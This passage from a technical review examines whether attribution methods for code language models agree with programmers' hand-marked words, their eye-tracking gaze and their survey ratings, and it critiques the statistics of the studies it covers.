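| CodeGen-2.7B, input-times-gradient | 13.3% | 0.00 | 61.5% | 0.31 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B, SHAP | 25.7% | 0.12 | 54.7% | 0.17 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B, last attention layer | 9.5% | −0.03 | 76.4% | 0.48 |
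| Random choice (estimated) | 11% | 0 | about 50% | about 0 |

The models in these rows are the same in both years, though one model outside them changed from InCoder-6.7B to InCoder-1.3B. The tasks changed from only HumanEval, which has long descriptions, in the 2023 version to mostly MBPP in the 2024 version. This explains why recall rose everywhere, including for random choice, but not why gradients and attention overtook SHAP.

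The researchers also changed how they selected words, from ranking words by the sum of their tokens' scores in 2023 to ranking the tokens themselves in 2024. Summing favours words that the tokeniser splits into many tokens, such as numbers and lists in worked examples, which programmers seldom mark. One of the 2023 counts fits this explanation, with numbers making up 15.7% of the top ten words by CodeGen's attention weights but only 5.0% of the words that programmers marked.

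SHAP's settings also changed, from the defaults in 2023 to only 50 altered prompts per explanation in 2024. If that made its scores noisier, it would also have lowered the agreement.

Neither version reports results that would separate these causes, such as the 2024 procedure applied to HumanEval alone. HumanEval supplies only 14% of the tasks in the 2024 averages, so gradients could still be near chance on its long descriptions with little effect on the averages.

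The comparison with programmers gives little support to the recommendation, in both versions, of methods that alter the prompt because they agree best with programmers. SHAP agreed best in 2023, but in 2024 it did worse than every gradient method at five and ten words. BERT masking agreed best in 2024, though only on some measures. The recommendation may still be sound for other reasons.

In the 2023 version, adjectives and adverbs made up 23.6% of the words the programmers marked but only 15.4% of CodeGen's top ten words under SHAP. These are words like "first" and "largest", and a program that doesn't implement one of them may well be wrong.

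### Do the scores explain wrong programs?

If a model overlooks part of a description, those words might have low scores. To look for such cases, Kou and colleagues sampled 211 of the 920 wrong programs that CodeGen-2.7B and GPT-4 had written, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. Two of the researchers studied each program and its BERT masking scores. A simple program took about five minutes and a complicated one up to 15, because they often had to debug the code to find out what was wrong.

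They linked 57 of the 211 errors, or 27%, to one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Programs |
|---|---|
| Low scores for a condition | 6 |
| Low scores for a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
| Low scores for an operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| Low scores for a data type | 7 |
| A high score for the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |

In an example of the first pattern, the task was to match a string with an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's code looked for "ab", which requires at least one "b", and none of the words in "followed by zero or more" was among the highest-scoring ones. In an example of the last pattern, the task was to find the *n*th Bell number. The word "bell" had a high score, but CodeGen wrote a function for factorials instead.

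The Bell number case shows a problem with the 27% figure. The model's scores agreed with what a programmer would have marked, but the code was wrong. The scores don't explain this error. More likely, CodeGen didn't know what a Bell number is. Excluding the last pattern leaves 32 programs, or 15% of the sample.

Even that figure lacks a control, because the researchers did not check how often marked words also had low scores when the program was correct. On average, CodeGen's top ten words under BERT masking missed 31% of the marked words, or about two of the seven in a typical description, and its top five missed 57%. Many correct programs therefore probably came from descriptions in which some important word scored low. The researchers also worked out what was wrong with each program before they judged its scores. Someone who knows that the code mishandles a condition will notice a low score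 for that condition and pass over the other low scores.

The patterns covered 31% of CodeGen's errors but only 8% of GPT-4's (three of 39 programs). This suggests that the approach is less useful for stronger models, although the GPT-4 sample is small and its BERT masking scores may be mostly noise.

In the 2023 version, Kou and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models agree more with programmers. They found no significant correlation, but with five models, only a near-perfect correlation would have been significant.

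### Naming the responsible tokens

In their study of CodeQ, Khati and colleagues showed 37 students and researchers five Python completions generated by codeparrot-small and five Java tests generated by BART-large. They asked the participants to name the input tokens responsible for selected parts of the output before showing them CodeQ's rationales.

The researchers compared the two sets of tokens using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

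$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the rationale for `None` in the `longest` function is `return`, "None" and "empty", and a participant names "list", "empty" and "None". The two sets share two of four distinct tokens, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. Two sets of seven tokens that share one token have a similarity of 1/13, or 0.077, so the overlap for completion was very small. If they shared three tokens, the similarity would be 3/11, or 0.27, roughly the result for test generation.

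Khati and colleagues read these numbers as showing a fundamental gap between how models and people reason. They don't say what random sets of tokens would score, and that score depends heavily on prompt length. Two random sets of seven tokens have an average similarity of about 0.04 in a prompt of 100 tokens and about 0.14 in a prompt of 30. So 0.074 could be about twice the chance level or half of it.

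A difference in size between two sets of tokens also limits their Jaccard similarity. If a participant names two tokens and the rationale has seven, the similarity can't exceed 2/7, or 0.29, even if the rationale contains both of the participant's tokens. CodeQ's rationales also include some tokens that few people would think to name. For example, the rationale the paper prints for `else` includes a line break and an equals sign.

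The sample was also small and unusual. Eight of the ten outputs contained errors, and it isn't clear what a person should name as responsible for a wrong token. The better result for test generation could be due to the task, the programming language, the larger model or the five particular examples, since all of these changed together. The explanations also describe models that the researchers had trained to handle partial inputs. After participants saw the rationales, more than half of their ratings agreed with them. This suggests that the participants' reasoning wasn't completely different from the models', though it may only show that people are easily persuaded.

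### A newer comparison, on bug reports

Apart from GPT-4, the models behind these results were weak even by the standards of 2024. The closest newer study concerns program repair, where the model has to fix a faulty function using a bug report. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) collected programmers' marks for 100 real reports, half about Python projects and half about Java projects. Four developers, all with at least five years of experience, took 25 reports each. They rated the importance of every section, picked the two most important and copied out the key phrases.

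The model was Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, run at a temperature of zero. The researchers removed one sentence or block of code at a time from the report, had the model write a new patch, and measured how much the new patch differed in meaning from the original. This is leave-one-out scoring with segments larger than single words. Like other leave-one-out scoring, it can miss the importance of information that appears in more than one part of the report. In 64 of the 319 reports scored this way, no single removal changed anything.

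Unlike the studies of code generation, this one compares successes with failures:

| Measure | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with developers' section ratings | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Same top section | 57% | 33% |
| Sections in common among the top two | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Precision of the top 20 tokens | 42% | 18% |
| Recall of the top 20 tokens | 13% | 5% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for the top two sections. The low recall is expected because the precision and recall together imply that developers' key phrases totaled roughly 65 tokens per report, so 20 tokens could cover less than a third of them.

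One developer marked each report, and the first author marked 40 of them again as a check. The rank correlation between the two sets of section ratings was 0.82. The model's agreement with developers on successful repairs is therefore fairly high, though lower than the agreement between two people.

The section results are hard to interpret because many reports seem to have only one section. The developers' top-two choices add up to 166 sections for 100 reports, so they must have picked only one section in about a third of the reports. In a report with one section, the model's top section automatically matches the developer's, as long as removing something changes the patch. If short, simple reports are also easier to fix, this could partly explain the difference between successes and failures. The precision of the top 20 tokens is less affected by this problem, and it still differs greatly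 between successes and failures.

It is unclear whether agreement with developers helps the model succeed, because a clearly written report may lead the developer and the model to the same sentence and also make the bug easy to fix. In a separate analysis of all 319 reports, Ehsani and colleagues found that the links between the scores and repair success hardly changed when they accounted for the benchmark's difficulty labels. They don't report the same check for agreement with developers, and a difficulty label doesn't measure how clear a report is.

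Tian and Zhang cite a similar result from Ning and colleagues in 2024, in which a model wrote more accurate database queries when its attention was closer to that of programmers. Both results are consistent with CodeParrot's high agreement and poor code. They link agreement to success across tasks, while the CodeParrot result comes from comparing models, whose attention layers may do different jobs.

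### What low agreement can mean

Kou and colleagues conclude from the low agreement that language models "do not reason programming tasks like human programmers". That may be true, but the agreement figures vary too much with the method to establish it. For CodeGen-2.7B, with the same tasks and the same programmers' marks, alpha at five words is −0.17 with attention weights from the first layer and 0.29 with BERT masking. Agreement is below chance with one method and above chance with the other, so at least one of them is wrong about which words the model depends on.

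The methods also can't be blamed for all of the disagreement. In the study of bug reports, agreement rose and fell with the model's success even though the method and the model stayed the same, which would not happen if the scores were pure noise.

The programmers and the methods also selected words by different criteria. The programmers marked what a person needs to know to solve the task, while BERT masking identifies the words that change the code's wording when replaced one at a time. The tie rule for `longest`, for example, matters to the task but may have no effect on the code. Conversely, one MBPP description asks for the powers of the elements in a list "using lambda function", and changing those last words could alter most of the code without altering its results. In both cases, even a perfect attribution method would disagree with programmers who marked the words perfectly. Participants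 in the CodeQ study were asked about the model, but they could answer only by guessing how it works.

The three explanations predict different results, so an experiment could distinguish between them for each disputed word. For example, if programmers marked "largest" but a method scored it low, an experimenter could change it to "smallest". If the code then returns the smallest element, the model uses the word, and the method either missed this or measured something else, such as whether the model can do without the word. Deleting "largest" would show which. If the code still returns the largest element after the change to "smallest", the model isn't using a word that the task depends on, and a programmer could have used the low score as a warning.

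## Comparing explanations of code summaries with where programmers look

An eye tracker can record which parts of a function programmers look at while they write a summary of it. Researchers can compare attribution scores with these recordings, as they can with words that programmers mark by hand. With eye tracking, programmers do the real task without having to decide which words matter, and every token gets a number instead of just a mark. However, programmers can look at code without relying on it.

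### What an eye tracker measures

Eyes move across code in quick jumps, with pauses between them called fixations. A fixation typically lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to *EyeTrans* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and readers take in most visual information during fixations. A token's fixation count is the number of times a reader's gaze rests on it, and its fixation duration is how long the gaze stays there. To compare slow and fast readers, researchers can divide a token's fixation duration by the total time the reader spent on the code.

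These measurements are too coarse to isolate single characters. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) estimated that their participants could see about seven characters across and three lines down at once, and so credited each fixation to the neighbouring characters as well. An eye tracker therefore cannot show whether a programmer noticed the `>` that decides ties in the loop version of `longest`.

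Researchers who treat gaze as a sign of thought rely on the "eye-mind assumption", which *EyeLayer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces to the psychologists Just and Carpenter. It holds that how long a reader fixates on something reflects the time they need to process it. But processing time measures effort, which can differ from importance. Someone summarising `longest` might understand the function's name at a glance but spend several seconds working out what `key=len` does. The name would get little gaze time even if it supplied most of the summary.

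### Where programmers look when they summarise Java

Studies of programmers summarising Java methods differ on which parts get the most attention. In 2014, Rodeghero and colleagues recorded ten professional programmers who read one method at a time. The programmers concentrated on the signatures and gave less attention to control flow (conditions and loops). In 2019, Abid and colleagues studied 18 developers who could browse the whole project in a code editor. These developers looked at the method bodies more than the signatures, spent a lot of time on calls to other methods, and tended to return to control-flow terms repeatedly instead of reading them for long.

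The different setups may explain part of the conflict. A developer who can open other files has more reason to study a call, and a longer body takes longer to read. The results also depend on the unit of measurement, since a signature can get more time per word than the body but less time in total.

The EyeTrans recordings come from 27 computer science students, who each summarised 24 or 25 short Java methods. They looked at a method for 27 seconds on average, with about 95 fixations. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the gaze moved from one kind of code to another:

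| Movement between | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Method declaration and variable declaration | 2,593 | 2,533 |
| Conditional statement and loop body | 2,189 | 2,179 |
| Conditional statement and method declaration | 1,615 | 1,588 |

These counts suggest that both signatures and control flow matter to readers, but they don't settle the conflict because they aren't adjusted for how common each kind of code is or how close together the two kinds usually are. For example, conditions are often inside loops, so a programmer reading line by line would move between them anyway.

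As with hand-marked words, programmers' agreement with each other sets a rough upper limit on how well models can match them. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) compared each participant's gaze with that of the others in three older datasets. The rank correlation was 0.46 in Rodeghero and colleagues' data, 0.38 in a later study of Java summaries, and 0.29 for programmers looking for bugs in C. Agreement also depended on the code. Participants' ordinary (not rank) correlations with the rest of the group ranged from 0.08 to 0.38 on one Java method and from 0.34 to 0.57 on another.

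A model can exceed this limit. Su and McMillan trained a small language model to predict gaze, and its predictions had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.47 with the programmers' gaze on the two Java datasets, slightly above the programmers' agreement with each other. A prediction of typical behaviour can match individuals better than they match one another because it lacks their personal quirks.

### Agreement with copy attention

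Paltenghi and Pradel compared programmers with models in *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021). The task was a very short form of summarisation, in which people and models saw the body of a Java method and had to supply its name. The 91 participants saw blurred code and had to move the mouse over tokens to make them readable. This gave 1,508 records of what they chose to read, without an eye tracker.

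The researchers tested two small models, a convolutional network from 2016 and a transformer from 2020. Besides regular attention, both have copy attention, which determines how likely the model is to copy a token from the code into its answer. In one of the test methods, the code repeatedly mentions `state` and the correct name is `updateState`, so copying is an obvious strategy.

Pradel and Paltenghi (2023) give the rank correlations in a talk of the same title:

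| Model and attention | All methods | Methods the model named fairly accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

In both models, copy attention moderately matched where programmers looked, while regular attention was almost unrelated to where they looked or slightly opposed to it. Copy attention is also more directly linked to the output, but it can explain only the words that the model copies.

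Agreement was higher when the models chose better names, but as with the bug reports, easy cases could explain both the agreement and the better names. If a good name already appears in the body, people are likely to uncover it and the model is likely to copy it.

### No general agreement with SHAP scores

The largest comparison for full-sentence summaries found no such agreement. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, used gaze recordings from 27 programmers, apparently the same ones as in EyeTrans, and scored 68 of the Java methods with SHAP. They tested six model setups, which were GPT-4, StarCoder, Code Llama, NeuralCodeSum (a small transformer built for summarisation), GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries in the prompt as examples.

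SHAP kept each model's summary fixed and estimated how much every code token affected every summary token. Li and colleagues added up the sizes of these effects, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

$$v_i = \sum_{o} |v_{i,o}|$$

Here $v_{i,o}$ is the effect of code token $i$ on summary token $o$. When a name consisted of several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' scores. They left out brackets, semicolons and similar symbols. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and the programmers' fixation counts or durations.

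For any pairing of a model with a human measure, at most 22% of the 68 methods had a statistically significant correlation. By comparison, any two models correlated significantly with each other on 85% of methods. The table shows the average correlation between models and programmers, counting only the methods where it was significant:

| Model | Fixation duration | Fixation count |
|---|---|---|
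| GPT-4 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 with example summaries | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| StarCoder | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Code Llama | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| NeuralCodeSum | −0.24 | −0.33 |

These averages need careful interpretation because they leave out most of the data. With 30 tokens, a correlation is significant only if it is above about 0.36 or below about −0.36, so the filter removes all the weak ones. Li and colleagues observe that the remaining correlations were mostly near 0.5 or −0.5. They conclude that the relationship varies a lot between methods, but the filter alone could produce much of that pattern.

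Even without the filter, though, the results probably wouldn't show general agreement. If the true correlation were weakly positive for most methods, most of the significant results would be positive too, and the averages would be well above zero, but 11 of the 12 averages are negative. The 22% doesn't show a real relationship in those methods either, because a reader's gaze tends to cover neighbouring tokens together. The tokens therefore aren't independent, and false positives should be more common than the usual 5%.

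Li and colleagues also sorted the tokens into 18 categories. Compared with the programmers, the models relied more on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and names defined outside the method. This is roughly what we would expect if gaze measures effort. A programmer may need time to work out a call to an unfamiliar method but can read an English comment quickly, and a model can base much of its summary on that comment.

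Finally, the researchers asked whether models wrote better summaries when their scores were closer to the programmers' gaze. An expert rated the summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. The correlations between these ratings and the models' agreement with gaze ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and none was significant. The test was weak because it again used only the cases where a model's scores correlated significantly with gaze. The published p-values imply about 48 cases out of a possible 408, enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship.

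### Why the two results differ

Model size can't be the main reason for the difference, because the results differ even for the same transformer design, NeuralCodeSum. Its copy attention had a correlation of 0.47 with people in Paltenghi and Pradel's study, but its SHAP scores had the most negative averages of all in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies used different training tasks, attribution methods and human measures.

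The attribution method seems to matter a great deal. Within the first study, switching from copy to regular attention lowered the transformer's score from 0.47 to −0.20. Copy attention favours words that could appear in the answer, and people looking for a name would naturally look for those words too. SHAP differs from both kinds of attention because it measures the effect of missing code.

The human measures differ too: some record which blurred tokens people uncover with the mouse, and others track their eyes. Paltenghi and his later co-authors switched to eye tracking because they worried that blurring makes people read unnaturally. But the mouse records may be closer to what people consider important, since participants had to choose what to reveal, whereas eyes pass over a lot of code on the way to something else.

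The tasks also gave people and models different information. Paltenghi and Pradel had to hide the method's name because it was the answer. Li and colleagues' study made the signature available, and renaming experiments show that names can strongly affect a model's summary. A model could base much of its summary on a name that a programmer reads in a fraction of a second.

Two scoring choices could have lowered the agreement in Li and colleagues' study. The first was averaging the model's scores over the pieces of each name. Long names tend to attract more fixations because they take up more of the screen, but averaging doesn't raise their scores to match, and it lowers them if only one piece matters. The second was leaving out brackets and semicolons, which removed an easy source of agreement because both people and copy attention probably favour names over punctuation.

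To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compute copy attention and SHAP scores for the same model on the same methods, then compare both with gaze and with mouse records, which neither study did.

*CogAdapt* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a weak positive relationship between human attention and model processing in more recent models, using a different kind of measurement. It compared recordings of 37 people reading 32 Java programs with internal activity in two models, such as how much the model's representation changed from one token to the next. The median rank correlation was 0.24 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.20 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This suggests that some code demands more processing from both people and models. It doesn't show which code the output depends on, because a model can process a token heavily and then write the same summary it would have written without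 that token.

### Predicting the next line a developer reads

Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues studied how developers move through code, rather than which parts they look at most. They recorded 25 developers answering questions about programs in Python, C++ and C#, such as whether two threads could wait for each other forever. They gave the same questions to CodeGen-16B, InCoder-6B and GPT-J-6B.

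They first compared total looking time with the models' attention weights. The rank correlation was about 0.2 for CodeGen and InCoder but only 0.04 for GPT-J, which learned mainly from ordinary text. They then developed "follow-up attention" to predict where a developer would look next. This method links two parts of the code if the tokens that attend to one part in one layer are similar to those that attend to the other part in the next layer. They think of this link as the model's equivalent of a reader's jump from one place to another.

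Follow-up attention predicted the line a developer would look at next with 47% accuracy for CodeGen, while predictions based on another developer's session reached 42.3%. Accuracy here means the overlap between the three lines the developer was most likely to look at next and the three lines the method predicted. On rank correlation, which takes all the lines into account, predictions based on another developer's session did better than follow-up attention (0.56 against 0.49).

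This task differs from summarisation. Developers answering a specific question look for particular places in the code, whereas those writing a summary need a general idea of the whole function. Many of the programs had around 100 lines, so developers had to scroll and search. Most importantly, follow-up attention links places in the code to each other, while an attribution score links a place in the code to the output. A link between a call and the function it calls could help an editor suggest what to read next, even if neither influenced the model's answer.

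CodeGen's results support this distinction. The method worked well even with only the first layers, and the researchers suggest that it may need little more than the model's initial representation of each token. Those layers come long before the model has computed an answer. CodeGen's answers were also fully or partly correct only 39% of the time, compared with almost 70% for the developers.

### Training models on gaze

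Other researchers have used gaze to improve models rather than to explain them. EyeTrans adds information about gaze movements to a small transformer's representation of the code. If a programmer looked from one part of the code to another, the two parts receive a shared component, which makes it easier for the model to connect them.

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 29.91% in choosing a function's name and up to 6.39% in writing a summary. The 29.91% is a relative gain in precision, from 40.0% to 52.0%, in a test where they hid half of the code tokens and added heavy noise. With little noise and the full dataset, the gain was about 3%. For summaries without added noise, ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, rose from 71.6 to 72.9.

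Even these gains may not come from what gaze reveals about code. The researchers had few methods, so they made thousands of variants by reordering parts of each one, then put 80% of the data in the training set and 20% in the test set. They don't say whether they kept all variants of a method in the same set. The ordinary transformer had an F1 score of 96.9% for function names even though the researchers had removed all the names from the code, so it had probably seen other variants of the test methods during training.

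Each variant also kept the gaze movements recorded for the original method, and the model received them during testing too. A particular series of movements could therefore identify the method. Researchers could check this by giving each method a fixed set of random movements. If those helped as much as real gaze, the benefit would not depend on where programmers look.

EyeLayer avoids both problems. It learns from the EyeTrans recordings where people tend to look, but it needs no gaze data when it summarises new code, and the gaze data and the summarisation data contain different methods. The module predicts up to three areas of focus in a function and adjusts the model's internal representation of the tokens there. The comparison was with the same models fine-tuned on the same summaries without the module:

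| Model | BLEU-4 without EyeLayer | BLEU-4 with EyeLayer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.31 | 16.18 | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.64 | 16.86 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.36 | 15.12 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.24 | 17.22 | 13.0% |
| CodeBERT | 14.35 | 15.39 | 7.2% |

These gains are consistent, but the module adds parameters as well as gaze data. A simpler version that also learned from gaze but had a single area of focus raised Llama-3.2-1B's score only from 14.31 to 14.63, so the module's design matters a lot. The EyeLayer paper does not report training the full module on shuffled recordings, which would isolate the contribution of gaze.

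ScanCoder (2026) replaces most of the eye tracking with simulated reading. It uses a small amount of gaze data and a computer model of human cognition to generate reading patterns, then gives more weight in training to the tokens those patterns emphasise. Patterns from C++ helped with Java tasks. The reported gains are up to 39% on CrystalBLEU for code completion and 22% on BERTScore for summaries. These percentages are hard to compare with EyeLayer's, because the models in the EyeLayer study already had BERTScores of 86 to 88 out of 100, and a relative gain of 22% would have taken them past the maximum. ScanCoder must have started from much lower scores or used a different scale.

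### Better summaries do not make an attribution faithful

If gaze training does improve summaries, that would show that gaze contains useful information for training, but not that any attribution method correctly identifies what a model uses. As with CodeQ's retraining, the result would also reveal little about what the original model depended on. The training may have helped because the original model ignored the code that programmers look at.

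Zhang and colleagues found that attention maps became simpler in EyeTrans and suggest that this could help people interpret the model's decisions. But training can make a model's attention resemble human attention without making it a good explanation of the model's output. Su and McMillan trained their model's attention weights directly to resemble gaze, so a high correlation afterwards mainly shows that the training worked. The model could still pass the information that determines its output through other attention heads or layers.

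For example, a summariser might describe `longest` as returning the longest string and leave out what happens with an empty list. After gaze training, its attention to `if not strings:` increases, and its summary now mentions that the function returns `None` for an empty list. The increased attention may not explain this improvement, even though it appears to, because the model may have learned from its training summaries that such functions often return `None` when there is nothing to compare. One could test this by replacing `return None` with `return ""` and generating a new summary. If the new summary still gives `None` as the return value, the model isn't using the line that its attention highlights.

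## How developers rate the explanations and whether they work better with them

Surveys about attribution for code have collected only developers' opinions on whether the highlighted text looks important and whether the highlights are useful. A developer who sees attribution scores for the `longest` prompt could answer yes to both and still be no more likely to notice that the function crashes on an empty list. The experiments that measured performance tested other aids, such as comments on the generated code.

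### Ratings of FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues recruited 37 people from their academic network. Eighteen were PhD students, nine were master's or bachelor's students, seven worked in industry, and three were postdocs or assistant professors. Each participant looked at six outputs from GPT-4.1-nano, three functions and three code summaries. The inputs had a small, medium or large number of segments. The survey showed each segment's percentage and highlighted the higher-scoring segments in stronger colours.

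Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the most intensely highlighted parts were also the most important for the output. They used the same scale to rate whether the highlights helped them understand the output, check it against the input, and decide whether to accept, modify or reject it.

For both tasks, the median rating was 4 on agreement and on usefulness. The middle half of the ratings mostly ran from 3 to 5, so roughly a quarter or more were neutral or negative. For one generation example, the median agreement rating was only 3.

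Vitale and colleagues report the answers about importance as ratings of faithfulness, but participants saw only the finished output, so the ratings measure whether they agreed with the explanation they were shown. One participant approved of a summarisation example because the two parts of the summary matched the two most highlighted parts of the code. The participant would have given the same approval to a method that scored segments by their resemblance to the output, without running the model. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment relies on perception and not on known correct explanations.

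They also found no significant difference between the agreement and usefulness ratings for the same example, and infer from this that people find faithful explanations useful. But participants may have formed one general impression of each example and repeated it in every answer.

One participant wrote that they "might mistakenly accept" code that handles the highlighted requirements well but ignores the rest. This could easily happen with the faulty version of `longest` that returns the last of several tied strings. Deleting the tie rule from the prompt doesn't change that code, so the rule may score 0%, and a developer who checks only the highlighted sentences would miss the bug. A more cautious developer might take the 0% as a reason to test for ties. The display could therefore prevent errors or cause them, depending on how people react to a low score, and opinion ratings can't show which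 is more common. Vitale and colleagues respond that the scores should support developers' decisions, not replace them.

Another participant planned to rewrite a prompt after seeing that the model put less emphasis on the part about regular expressions. Vitale and colleagues recommend a similar routine but did not test it. The developer finds a neglected requirement, emphasises it, regenerates the code and checks that the requirement's score has risen. When North and colleagues tried an automated version with gradients, choosing the lowest-scoring requirement worked little better than choosing one at random. Even if the score rises, the new code may not meet the requirement.

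### Ratings of CodeQ

Khati and colleagues contacted 86 people and kept 37 complete responses, from 22 students and 15 researchers. After participants had named the tokens they thought responsible for each output, they saw CodeQ's rationales for the same ten outputs and rated them. At the end they rated the method as a whole:

| Statement about CodeQ | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
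| Useful for fine-tuning a code model | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Useful for interpreting a model's output | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Useful for inferring causal relationships | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| Useful for selecting training and test data | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Useful for debugging a code model | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Informative, code completion | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Informative, test generation | 79% | 11% | 10% |
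| Easy to read, code completion | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Easy to read, test generation | 59% | 14% | 27% |

The usefulness ratings are predictions, because nobody fine-tuned or debugged a model during the study. They are also surprisingly high, given how many people struggled with the graphics. Although 84% found CodeQ useful for interpreting output, only 52% found the completion graphics easy to read, so at least 32% found it useful without finding those graphics easy to read. The listed uses don't include deciding whether generated code is correct, which is the use that matters most to an ordinary programmer.

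Participants agreed with the rationales much less often than they called the method useful. Agreement was 53.6% for code completion and 62% for test generation. An explanation can be useful even when programmers disagree with it, because one that looks wrong can alert them to bad code. If a rationale for `else` contains a line break and an equals sign, a programmer may disagree with it and become suspicious of the code, and eight of the ten outputs did contain errors.

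Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a participant might think that the model didn't use those tokens, or that it did but shouldn't have. Khati and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that the model reasons differently from people, while Vitale and colleagues take high agreement as a sign that their scores are faithful. If both readings were allowed, no result could count against an attribution method, because low agreement would count against the model instead.

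Khati and colleagues asked participants whether each output was correct before showing them the rationales. For the stage afterwards, they report only the agreement ratings and no second answer about correctness, so the study can't show whether the rationales improved people's judgement. They advise caution about claims that CodeQ helps in real work, because no participant used it for a programming task.

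### Three methods side by side

Kou and colleagues asked people to compare attribution methods. They recruited 22 students through a computer science department's mailing lists, with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience. The students read eight randomly chosen task descriptions and the code that CodeGen-2.7B had written for them. For each task, they then saw the ten highest-scoring tokens according to SHAP, input-times-gradient and attention weights. The order was random and the methods had no names. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

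| Method | Matches my own attention | I want to see this in real life |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.13 | 5.04 |
| Input-times-gradient | 4.59 | 4.56 |
| Attention weights | 3.62 | 3.48 |

The students also rated SHAP highest for explaining why the code was right or wrong, 0.59 points above gradients and 1.26 above attention weights. Its lead over gradients in the last column is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). The attention scores are from the last layer in the paper's description of the study but from all layers in its results, so it isn't clear which version the students disliked.

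SHAP's first place is surprising, because it came behind input-times-gradient when Kou and colleagues compared the methods' attributions with words that programmers had marked in advance. The students and the programmers were different people, and there were only eight tasks, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But researchers shouldn't substitute approval of a displayed explanation for agreement with words marked beforehand, since the two measures can rank methods differently.

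The display may also have made it harder for students to disagree. Most of the 1,138 tasks come from MBPP, whose descriptions are usually one sentence long. Ten highlighted tokens can cover much of that sentence, so a student can probably find several important words among them whichever method is used.

Even after seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students said they lacked confidence or trust in the model. Kou and colleagues conclude that programmers need richer explanations. But CodeGen-2.7B solved only 23.7% of the tasks in the wider study, so about six of the eight programs were probably wrong, and distrust was the right response. The students were asked about trust only at the end, so we can't tell whether the highlights raised or lowered their trust.

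Some students wanted to know which words in the description had led to which parts of the code, and a participant in the FeatureSHAP survey asked for much the same thing. Neither study's highlights could show this, because each prompt had a single set of scores for the whole output.

### Comparing the three surveys

The surveys differ in several ways that make their ratings hard to compare:

| | Vitale and colleagues | Khati and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
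|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37, from the researchers' academic network | 37 of 86 people contacted | 22 students from one department's mailing lists |
| Examples | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Models | GPT-4.1-nano | codeparrot-small, BART-large | CodeGen-2.7B |
| Correct outputs | Not reported | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
| Other explanations for comparison | None | None | Two other attribution methods |
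| Condition without an explanation | None | None | None |

People who know the researchers may give higher ratings, and people who finish a long questionnaire about explanations are probably more interested in them than most developers. Comparing methods partly avoids this problem, because general goodwill should raise all the ratings. The students also rated attention weights below the neutral point of 4, so they did not approve of everything. But SHAP's rating of 5.13 has no baseline, such as a rating for highlights on ten randomly chosen content words. If students had also given those a 5, SHAP's rating would mean little.

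The mix of correct and faulty outputs matters even more when researchers measure decisions. In an invented example, a developer reviews ten correct functions and ten faulty ones. Without highlights, the developer accepts six of the correct functions and four of the faulty ones, which makes 12 right decisions out of 20. Highlights then increase the developer's confidence, and the developer accepts eight correct functions and six faulty ones, which is still 12 right decisions. The developer might sincerely report that the highlights helped with accepting code, even though the decisions were no better overall and included accepting two more faulty functions.

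With 16 correct functions and four faulty ones, the same change in confidence would raise the share of right decisions from 60% to 72%. This would look like progress, although the developer would also accept a larger share of the faulty functions. An experiment with a strong modern model could easily produce this mix of functions, because most of the short functions it writes would be correct. Researchers therefore need to report decisions about correct and faulty code separately.

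They could also test the FeatureSHAP participant's fear directly by choosing some faulty functions that violate a high-scoring requirement and others that violate a low-scoring one. If highlights help people find violations of high-scoring requirements but make them miss violations of low-scoring ones, an overall average could hide both effects.

### Experiments that measured performance

No published experiment appears to have tested whether developers check generated code better when they see attribution scores for the prompt. The closest experiments tested comments, explanations or highlights on the generated code.

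*Ivie* (2024) tested a tool that shows short explanations beside code that a model has just generated. Programmers answered questions about the code more accurately (p < 0.001) and faster (p = 0.011) with the tool than with a chat assistant. This is good evidence that explanations next to the code can help people understand it. But the explanations describe what the code does, not which part of the prompt led to it.

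*Viverra* (2026) tested annotations that state verified facts about C programs. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions, and those who saw the annotations were more accurate on eight of them and took less time overall. However, the researchers based each question on one of the verified facts, so participants may have read some answers directly from the annotations. The results are weaker evidence about whether people would find a bug that no annotation mentions.

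Both tools can help even if they aren't faithful to the model, because a true statement about a program is useful regardless of what the model depended on.

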